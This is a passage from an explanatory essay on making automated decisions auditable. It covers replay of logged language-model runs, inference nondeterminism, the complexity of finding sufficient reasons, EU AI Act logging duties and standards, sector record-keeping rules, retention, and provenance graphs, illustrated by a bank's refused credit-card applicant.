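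The software in Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026) records the model's responses as well as the tools'. It computes a hash, a short identifier, from each complete request to the model. During a replay, it uses the hash to look up the recorded response instead of calling the model. Nakajima's worked example, an investigation of three companies, has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A user can also branch a run partway through. If they change a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the software needs no new model calls for the first 149 steps, because those responses come from the log.

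The rest of the program must then behave identically each time, so it must not read the clock or generate random numbers itself. A strict mode compares the replay with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. Nakajima gives a design and an example but does not evaluate the method. It reproduces everything except the model's own computation. The bank still has to run the model to get the activations, or to find out what the model would have answered if the applicant had earned more.

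How the bank files its records also matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested 44 records left by language-model agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find requested evidence with a limited number of lookups. When the files were ordered by stage of work and linked to each other, it found all of the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2 per cent of the evidence when the same files were in no order, and 27.6 per cent when it had only the final files. No decisions could be replayed in either case. More lookups might have helped with the disordered files, but they could not have recovered the intermediate results missing from the final files.

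### Retired models and changed data

A bank that rents a model from another company may lose access to it before anyone complains about a decision. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. The bank could use that time to replay decisions already in dispute, but it can't know which other decisions people will question later.

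Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its customers cannot run those weights, although it hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down. The bank can depend more on a model whose weights it holds itself than on either arrangement.

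The interface can change as well. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. A stored request that includes the setting produces an error under that version, even if the model it names is still running.

Frozen responses solve the problem of changed data only if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Khatchadourian points out that a replay needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the record. If the tools can change anything, such as the status of a complaint, the bank also has to restore the original state before each replay.

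Some changing data is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran over two calendar days, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts produced different outputs on different processors, but none would have done so without the date change. The bank therefore needs the exact prompt that reached the model. It also needs what the applicant originally typed, as the pharmacist's job title showed, because neither record can replace the other.

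### Why the same model can write different text

Even with the same model and prompt, a replay can produce different text. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

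A server usually processes several customers' requests in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server was. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured this with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The temperature was 0, so the model always took the most probable token, but the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" still produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

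With software that added the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with this software, or 42 after some improvement. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the numerical effects of batching, so storing the seed is no substitute for this software.

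Hardware makes a difference too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve configurations, varying the batch size and the type and number of GPUs, the processors that run most language models. Again the models always chose the most probable token. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering on competition mathematics problems. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation across the twelve configurations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In a 32-bit format, both fell to zero. The accuracy of a model of similar size that doesn't write out long reasoning varied by only 1.7 points in the 16-bit format.

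Long outputs are vulnerable because a single changed token can send all the later text in another direction. Cooper and colleagues model this with a simple formula. If each token has a probability p of changing between two machines, the chance that an output of L tokens differs somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of differing, an answer of 100 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of differing and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance. In one study, ten times the precision gave roughly a tenth as many changes, but no level of precision eliminated them.

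Their own experiments compared three types of GPU, using three models and four sets of problems. These are the results for the proportion of problems on which at least two types of GPU produced different text:

| Method | Problems with different text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit calculation | 31 to 100 per cent |
| 32-bit calculation, using Yuan and colleagues' method | 0 to 0.51 per cent |
| 32-bit calculation with additions in a fixed order | 0 to 0.08 per cent |

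The 0.08 per cent was a single problem, which the researchers traced to a part of the model where they had not fixed the order of additions. Their method also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than Yuan and colleagues' method. Reproducible inference is thus nearly solved for models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU. But someone has to choose it before the decision, because software installed afterwards cannot recover the order in which a busy server running ordinary 16-bit software added its numbers.

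The bank can avoid much of this trouble if it only wants to examine the activations. It can store the text the model wrote and feed it back through the same model, which then doesn't have to choose any tokens. The recomputed activations will still differ slightly from the originals. In Cooper and colleagues' 16-bit tests, the gap between the two leading tokens typically shifted by 0.06 on a logarithmic scale, which matters only where the two were already very close.

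An agent that repeats a decision may have taken different steps to reach it. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on synthetic financial tasks. On one task, handling faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials for 84 per cent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent. In one case, all three runs quarantined a trade with a negative price, but only one also called the tool for alerting a human. These requests used the provider's default temperature, so random sampling may explain much of the variation.

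An explanation based on such a replay could describe steps the original run never took. One matching result is also weak evidence that a system is stable. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another the rest, three trials will all match 73 per cent of the time, and eight trials only 43 per cent.

### From a replay to a reason

Suppose the replay works perfectly. The bank obtains the refusal again, along with every activation, and still has nothing to write to the applicant. She could use a statement such as "we refuse everyone with a score below 600". This is a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the rest are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define it for a model M whose inputs are all yes-or-no features. For an applicant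 x, a set S of her features is a sufficient reason if

M(z) = M(x) for every possible applicant z who matches x on all the features in S.

Suppose the bank uses this small decision tree:

- Is the income below £30,000?
  - If yes, is the job temporary?
    - If yes, refuse.
    - If no, refuse when the agency score is below 600 and otherwise approve.
  - If no, refuse when the agency score is below 600 and otherwise approve.

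The applicant has a low income, a job in the "temporary worker" category and a score of 580. The program checks her income, then her job, and refuses. Those two facts together are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Neither is sufficient alone, because someone with a score of 700 and only one of the two would get the card. But her score is sufficient by itself, since every branch refuses applicants with a score below 600. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore a fact the program never checked in her case.

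This is useful for her to know because the bank will still refuse her even if she persuades it that a locum pharmacist isn't a temporary worker. She could not learn this from the path through the tree, although the path is the more faithful account of how the program reached its decision. A complete process record and a short reason can both be correct even if they contain entirely different facts.

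Finding the reason was easy with three features, but with 60 there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) sets of features to consider. Testing one set of ten by brute force means trying every combination of the other 50, or about 10¹⁵ cases. The bank avoided storing the decision space, but it would still have to check those cases to find the reason this way.

### How hard the smallest reason is to find

Some models allow a shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision. One is the perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, much like the bank's scorecard. On that card the applicant had 20 points for her score, 15 for her income and 5 for her time at her address, with a pass mark of 55. If the maximums are 50, 30 and 10, or 90 in all, she lost 30 points on her score, 15 on her income and 5 on her address. The bank starts from 90 and subtracts the largest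 losses first. Subtracting the loss on her score leaves 60, which would still pass, and subtracting the loss on her income leaves 45, which would not. Her score and income together are therefore enough to guarantee a refusal, though no single fact is enough.

This takes little more than sorting a list. Barceló and colleagues compared the difficulty of several such questions across three kinds of model:

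| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but nobody knows a method that always finds one that quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can check a counterexample in polynomial time, but again no known method always finds one that quickly. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ (Sigma-2-p) are probably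 harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. The search is this hard for multilayer networks because the program must find a small set of features and also establish that no combination of values for the other features changes the output.

Barceló and colleagues prove the tree results for a slightly wider class of models. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) restates the hardness result for decision trees themselves. Whether trees or perceptrons are harder to explain depends on the question. Counting how many of the possible ways to complete a half-filled form would lead to approval takes polynomial time for a tree but is intractable in general for a perceptron.

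These worst-case results show that, on standard assumptions, no program can quickly find the smallest reason for every tree or every network, but the bank's own tree may still be easy. If it has 100 features and the bank wants a reason with no more than three, there are only 166,750 sets to try, and each check on a tree is quick. The bank can also settle for an irreducible reason, which no longer guarantees the refusal if any fact is removed. For a tree, it can start with all the applicant's features and try removing each in turn, leaving it out only if the rest still guarantee the refusal. Depending on the order, this may end with her income and job or with only her score, but it always finishes in polynomial time.

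The results also don't measure how well people understand an explanation. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. The choice of model can still make explanations easier to find. If a network computes named concepts and then adds them up like a scorecard, finding the smallest reason in terms of those concepts is as easy as it is for a perceptron.

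### The 2025 and 2026 extensions

In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) ask which restrictions make the hard problems manageable. They look for methods whose running time is at most f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant and k measures something that may be small in practice, such as the length of the explanation or the number of rules. The function f can grow very fast with k, but it doesn't depend on n. If n is 100 and k is 5, a method that takes 2ᵏ · n² steps needs 320,000, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10 billion.

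Their analysis covers decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and groups of such models that vote. Restrictions that help with one kind of model may not help with another. For an unordered set of if-then rules, they prove that finding which features to change to reverse a decision is probably still intractable in this sense, even when only a few need to change. Barceló and colleagues had shown that the same question can be answered in polynomial time for a tree. A designer who chose rules over a tree because they look simpler could therefore make one of the applicant's most likely questions harder to answer.

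Bassan and colleagues address a different complaint about sufficient reasons, that the requirement is too strict. A reason that must fix the output whatever values the other features take can end up including nearly all the features. They therefore study reasons that fix the output with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

This relaxation makes the search harder in one respect, because adding a true fact can weaken the reason. If all eight combinations of income, job and score in the small tree are equally common, five of the eight, or 62.5 per cent, lead to refusal. The bank also refused a man with a high income, a permanent job and a score of 580. Only half of applicants with a high income are refused, so mentioning his income lowers the probability of refusal from 62.5 to 50 per cent. A program therefore can't establish that a reason is irreducible just by checking that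 no single fact can be removed. Finding even an irreducible probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees.

Explanations of a whole model are easier to find. Such an explanation is a set of features that, averaged over all applicants, is enough to predict the model's output with the chosen probability. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, so removing features one at a time works. When the average is taken over a fixed dataset, such as last year's applications, the method takes polynomial time even for a neural network. They also prove that a program can find a set within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. For a single decision on the same data, the problem remains NP-hard, and no such guarantee is possible. The bank could thus efficiently work out which features generally matter to its model, but might still be unable to work out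 why the model refused one woman.

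## Choosing which events to log in different fields

The bank built its log schema around the questions that applicants and auditors ask about credit cards. Lawmakers who want logs from credit models, medical scanners and exam-marking software can't require a field as specific as "spending limits tried", so they describe what the logs are for and leave others to work out which events to record.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does this for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the logging duty, which is short. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and those events must serve three purposes:

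- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it once it is in use
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

The bank built its own system, so it is both provider and deployer. All three purposes of logging in Article 12 concern people who run or supervise a system. None of them is to explain a refusal to an applicant, although other EU provisions give her a right to an explanation. The bank could arguably meet Article 12 by logging every fall in accuracy, failed call to the credit agency and new version of its model, and still be unable to tell her which address the agency matched.

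Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives a concrete list of what to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems compare people's features, such as faces in a crowd, with a database, without those people's active involvement. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

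A list is possible here because all these systems run a search. If police stop the wrong man, an investigator can use the log to establish which database his face matched and which officers confirmed the match. The list leaves out faces that did not match, so if the system misses a wanted woman as she walks past the camera, the minimum log holds no image of her. Storing every passing face would be a far greater intrusion.

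### Dates and retention periods

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment (National Law Review). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the bank starts using its risk model in 2027 and never changes its design significantly, Article 12 may never apply to it.

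The Act also requires providers (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) and deployers (the European Commission's *Article 26*) to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

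Keeping log entries for six months would be enough for an applicant who complains after three weeks, but not for one who asks why the bank approved her two years ago. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so the bank may still have a full description of its log more than nine years after deleting the entries.

### From a general duty to a list of events

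Technical standards are supposed to turn "relevant events" into a list that a programmer can use. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out their draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May 2026.

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. An event therefore occurs when the credit agency fails to reply, or when an employee fails to review a case that the system has passed on. No system could log every such event, so under the draft, logs record events according to pre-defined criteria.

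The provider works out these criteria by analysing risks. It identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and hazardous situations, in which people are exposed to them. It then looks for events that would help someone analyse those situations. One hazard for the bank is an agency record that mixes up two people, and the hazardous situation arises when the system assesses an applicant on such a record. The bank might therefore log every mismatch between the address on the form and the address the agency matched, along with any corrected score the agency sends later.

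Another bank could apply the same method and get a different list. The draft relies on a companion standard, CEN's *AI Risk Management*, which requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

CEN's logging draft bases the required level of traceability on the characteristics of the hazardous situation, beginning with whether any of the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. That may take days or weeks after a car crash, but years if a program overlooks a small tumour on a scan.

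According to the draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank could meet this standard with a log showing that the approved model had assessed a genuine card application. The log wouldn't need to show whether her score or her income led to the refusal.

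The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The reason for such a clause is that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, according to an international draft on the same subject, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). What matters can also change with users' needs and operating conditions. For example, after fifty complaints about job categories, the bank might add a field for the applicant's own description of her job.

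After such a change, an auditor who finds no job description in an old entry may not be able to tell whether the applicant left the box empty or the field did not yet exist. The bank can prevent this by recording the schema's version number in every entry and keeping the old versions of the schema.

### The international standard

That international draft is an earlier version of ISO/IEC 24970, which prEN 18229-1 builds on. According to its summary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one relates it to the AI Act.

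ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft when Smith wrote in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 at the end of May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 in June. Lenders would then have about six months to adapt their systems to the finished standards before the duty begins.

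Under the 2025 draft that CEN circulated, a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, a severity rating and a payload, which is the recorded data itself. The details that distinguish a loan decision from a lane change have to go in the payload. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema.

Much of the information that VDE lists as required concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. Software that wrongly refuses someone while working as designed produces no error code. But the draft includes a user's request and its outcome among the triggers for logging, so the refusal should at least appear in the log.

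The applicant may get more help from the requirement that the technical documentation explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them the system logs. If the bank chooses not to log the address the agency matched, someone has to write down why. An auditor can then challenge the choice before it leaves an applicant without an answer.

### Four fields with rules of their own

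Several fields had record-keeping rules before the AI Act, and their legislators had particular disputes in mind.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to request them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your estimated risk was 31 per cent and our limit is 20" would probably not be enough. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the other recorded information it used and a copy of the notice for 25 months, just long enough to compare an application with one made two years earlier. Under this rule, the lender might also have kept the words "locum pharmacist" from the application.

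UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. Each car must have a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. It logs when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry records the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. These entries can show whether the car or the human was driving, but not why the car braked.

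How long recorders keep data depends partly on national law. Under the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, manufacturers state how long their recorders retain data in the UK and how to download it. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* adds that authorised parties must be able to retrieve the data in a standardised format, with protection against tampering. The rules are still developing, and according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), the UN's vehicle forum endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025 while a working group explored how to include them in new regulations.

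Rules on what to record in medicine differ between countries. In Germany, section 630f of the Civil Code requires whoever treats a patient to record the history, diagnoses, examinations, findings, treatments, their effects and the patient's consent, and to keep the file for ten years after treatment ends. The duty applies to the treatment, not to any software used in it. If a program marks one shadow on a scan and disregards another, the list of required items does not expressly include the program's version or the shadow it disregarded.

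In securities trading, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires high-frequency trading firms to keep detailed records of their orders for five years. They include a code identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. Firms must also record cancelled orders, because traders can manipulate prices by placing orders they intend to cancel.

| Field and rule | Unit of decision | Mandatory record | Who is likely to ask | How long afterwards |
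|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: US Regulation B | One application | Application, information used, notice and reasons | Applicant, regulator | 60 days to request reasons; records kept for 25 months |
| Automated driving: UN Regulation 157 | A change in who is driving, or an emergency | Type of event, reason, date and time | Police, insurers, accident investigators | Usually soon after a crash; storage depends partly on national law |
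| Medicine: German Civil Code | A course of treatment | History, findings, diagnoses, treatments, consent | Patient, court | Often years later; file kept for ten years after treatment |
| Securities trading: EU 2017/589 | One order, including changes and cancellation | Order details in time sequence, person or algorithm responsible | Financial supervisor | Up to five years |

These fields will still have different rules under the AI Act. Article 12 will cover the bank's credit model and many medical devices. But by August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law, including medical device law, already gives enough protection to limit some of the Act's duties. Cars stay under vehicle law, and most of the Act, including Article 12, does not apply to them directly. Annex III does not list trading algorithms.

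### Why a single schema does not fit them all

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry a common recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine had caused an accident.

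Choosing which events to log is easier in aviation than in most fields, because airliners have similar instruments and investigators ask similar questions after every crash. The draft open standard for the ethical black box that Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published in 2022 covered only social robots, which interact with people in places such as care homes. This narrow scope let them specify which data to record, including sensor readings, movements and control decisions.

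A common schema for different fields is difficult partly because it's hard to decide what counts as one decision. A lane-keeping system might recalculate its steering 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour. A note in UN Regulation 157 mentions a recommended capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, which is about 14 a day. That is enough because the regulation logs changes of driver between human and system and ignores individual steering corrections. If a common schema required one entry per decision, engineers would disagree about whether to count the corrections or the changes of driver.

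The events worth logging can differ even within a field. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. If a vehicle has no driver on board, a log of demands that the driver take over would be of little use.

The required precision of timestamps also varies. The EU's 2017 rules on business clocks allowed a high-frequency trader's clock to differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds. The tolerance for a lane-keeping recorder is one second, 10,000 times as much. A financial supervisor could not use timestamps that coarse to tell which of two orders a millisecond apart came first, but a car maker trying to establish who was driving would gain almost nothing from 100-microsecond precision.

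Some words mean different things in different fields. "Exposure" means money at risk to a trader and a dose of radiation to a radiologist. An "override" might be a driver turning the wheel, or a loan officer approving someone whom the model would refuse. Other terms belong to a single field. The European Union's rules for crash recorders define "ABS activity", meaning that the anti-lock brakes are controlling the car's braking, and "lateral delta-V", a change in sideways velocity, neither of which a bank would use. Software can translate between two names for the same thing, but a shared data field called "override" would mix incidents that have little in common.

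Harms differ between fields in ways that affect what a log must hold. Under CEN's logging draft, harm means injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A trading algorithm that loses its clients ten million euros might therefore cause no harm in this sense. A list of events based on this definition could leave out most of what a financial supervisor looks for.

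Harms also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Crash recorders continuously overwrite recent data in temporary memory and make a lasting record when something such as a collision triggers them. This saves a lot of storage, but it works only if the harm sets off a sensor. When the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, nothing triggers a lasting record, because the system handles her like anyone else it refuses. Discrimination against a group may show only across thousands of applications. The bank therefore has to keep the log entries for ordinary decisions too.

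General-purpose systems are difficult to log even with better definitions, because the company that makes a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to summarise meetings or to investigate credit complaints. The company can log requests, responses and model versions, but it can't provide a field for the agency's matched address if it doesn't know that the model will be used for credit complaints.

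Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an existing AI system to a high-risk one can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the original provider to then cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

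Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider will need, though some open-source tools are exempt. The bank should use that agreement to specify log fields before it starts using a supplier's model, because nobody can add missing events afterwards.

### A common core with extensions

There is still a case for different fields sharing part of a schema. Auditors could reuse their tools, suppliers could support one basic format, and investigators could combine logs from different systems. After a motorway crash, for example, an insurer's software might refuse a claim because of what the car recorded. A reviewer would need to match the insurer's entries to the car's, which is much easier if both record times and software versions the same way.

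In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They find similar gaps under different names in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and inadequate human oversight. They conclude that engineers in these fields face the same problem, and outline a path towards a shared framework comparable to the graded certification used for aircraft and cars.

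Their evidence comes entirely from engineering fields with physical or computational constraints. None of the four has an equivalent of the refused applicant, who wants to know why a company treated her differently from her brother. It is therefore worth trying out a common core on two fields that are further apart. This is how seven shared fields might look for the refused card and for a car that demands that its driver take over:

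| Core field | Refused credit card | Takeover demand |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the system refused the application | When the car issued the demand |
| Version | Risk model, spending rules and limit in force | Lane-keeping software |
| Type of event | Refusal | Takeover demand |
| Stated reason | Low agency score | Driver not responding |
| Human involvement | No employee saw the file | Driver took the wheel after six seconds |
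| Person affected | The applicant | Driver, passengers and unknown road users |
| Earlier event | Credit agency's reply | System switched on |

The core works well for questions about the system as a whole. If engineers find a fault in one software version, they can list every refusal or takeover demand it produced. In both fields, they can also see what happened just before and whether a human intervened.

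"Person affected" works less well, because the car cannot record a cyclist it failed to detect. "Stated reason" is misleading because it means different things in the two fields. The bank's reason should help the applicant understand and contest a judgment about her, while the car's reason only identifies the condition that triggered the demand. A combined count of "reasons" from both logs would therefore be meaningless.

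Answering contrastive questions about either system requires data beyond the core. To explain why it did not offer a lower spending limit, the bank needs the estimated risk at £500. To explain why the car demanded a takeover rather than slowing down by itself, the manufacturer might need the obstacles the car detected, their distances and the manoeuvres it considered. UN Regulation 157 does not require the car's recorder to store these either. Nearly all the data needed to answer a "why" question has to come from extensions written by people in each field.

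A small core of shared fields is still worth adopting, because using different formats for times and versions benefits no one. ISO/IEC 24970 already leaves room for extensions in its payload. Each core field should distinguish "not applicable" from "not recorded", or car logs will appear to have thousands of defective entries about affected persons. The danger is that a company fills in the core, passes a format check and treats the extension as optional.

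### Keeping records long enough, but no longer

Keeping a log for eight years may help an organisation answer a patient's later question, but someone could steal or misuse the diagnoses in it throughout that time. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The European Union's 2026 amendment restates that data protection law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act, and both of the Act's retention rules allow that law to override the six-month minimum. But organisations may keep data that they need to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, so much of the argument is about how long a claim remains likely.

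Existing retention periods often end before the deadline for bringing a claim. An American applicant generally has five years to sue for credit discrimination, but Regulation B requires the lender to keep the applicant's file for only 25 months. In Germany, some claims for injury to health can be brought up to 30 years after the act that caused it, but the medical file has to be kept for only ten. Keeping every file until the last claim expires would protect a few people but reduce everyone else's privacy.

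The bank can reduce the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each group of fields. It could keep complete entries for the period in which applicants usually complain, then delete names and addresses but keep the inputs, model version and result so that it can still check for discrimination. Some people may still be easy to recognise without their names, such as a locum pharmacist with a known income in a small town. The bank would also have difficulty finding her entry if she complained after her name was deleted. When a complaint arrives, the bank should suspend deletion of the entries concerned, which will affect few entries because few people complain.

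For some police searches, the AI Act more strictly separates the record of a search from the personal data involved. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, if a court or authority rejects a request to use biometric identification on recorded material to find a suspect, the police must stop the search and delete the linked personal data. They must still document each use in the police file, so a record of the search remains after the data is deleted.

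Deletion can also suit the organisation, since a complaint is harder to prove without a record. German medical law partly corrects this incentive. If a doctor fails to record an essential measure, or discards the file before the ten-year retention period ends, the court presumes under section 630h of the Civil Code that the measure was not carried out, unless the doctor proves otherwise. This gives the court a default answer where an auditor working from the log alone could only return "undecidable". After ten years, the doctor may discard the file without triggering the presumption, and a patient who discovers the injury later has to prove the case without the file or the presumption.

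## Recording multi-stage decisions as provenance

Even a log with all the right fields may not show how its entries are connected. The bank's log could contain the application form, the agency score of 580, the estimated risk of 31 per cent and the limit of 20 per cent without showing that the score came from another company and the limit from a manager. These links matter whenever a decision depends on data sources, rules and people as well as a model. Provenance is a record of the data, activities and people that produced a result, and of how they are linked.

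*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes such a record, built with the ICO for a simulated lender. The lender's software approved low-risk loans, rejected those with a risk above 50 per cent and passed the rest to a loan officer. In one example, the model estimated a risk of 35 per cent and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the loan, so an explanation of the model alone would not have explained the rejection.

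### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general format for provenance called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a form, a credit score or a trained model. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as when software estimates a risk. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

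Four relations do most of the work of linking them:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the refused card |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The run of the risk model used the applicant's details |
| was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | The 31 per cent was generated by that run |
| was derived from | One entity came from another or was affected by it | The model's inputs were derived from her form |
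| was attributed to | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The score of 580 was attributed to the credit agency |

The names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened, not what a program should do. The links point from later things to earlier ones, as W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains, so an investigator can start at the refusal and work back. A revised thing counts as a new entity, so when the bank lowers its limit from 35 to 20 per cent, earlier decisions remain linked to the old limit.

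Derivation is harder to define than the other relations. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. PROV requires some influence between the two entities but does not specify what counts as influence, so whoever designs the record has to decide.

### From a graph to a sentence

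In the requirements phase of Explainability-by-Design, the legal engineer lists the required explanations. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the engineering phase that follows. A data engineer receives the list, with the minimum content of each explanation and an example of its wording, and carries out four tasks.

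The first task is to model the provenance of a decision. The engineer finds where the required data enters the system, which activities connect it to the decision, and who is responsible for each part. For the refused card, the graph might contain these links:

- The application form was attributed to the applicant, and the credit report, with its score of 580, to the agency.
- The model's inputs were generated by a preparation step, which used the form and the report. They were derived from both.
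- The estimate of 31 per cent was generated by a run of the risk model, which used the inputs and version 7 of the model. It was derived from the inputs.
- The refusal was generated by a limit check, which used the estimate and the limit of 20 per cent. It was derived from both.
- The limit was attributed to the bank's head of lending.

Because the form and the model's inputs are separate entities, the graph holds both "locum pharmacist" and "temporary worker". It also shows that the change happened in the preparation step.

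Nobody has to draw this graph again for each applicant. Moreau, Batlajery and colleagues, in *A Templating System to Generate Provenance*, describe templates, which are provenance graphs with placeholders where the particulars belong. While the system runs, it logs only the values for the placeholders, called bindings. A separate program later puts the values into the template to produce the full graph. The bank ran its model twice for this applicant, so it would fill the same template twice:

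| Placeholder | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Inputs | Her details, standard card | Her details, £500 card |
| Model | Version 7 | Version 7 |
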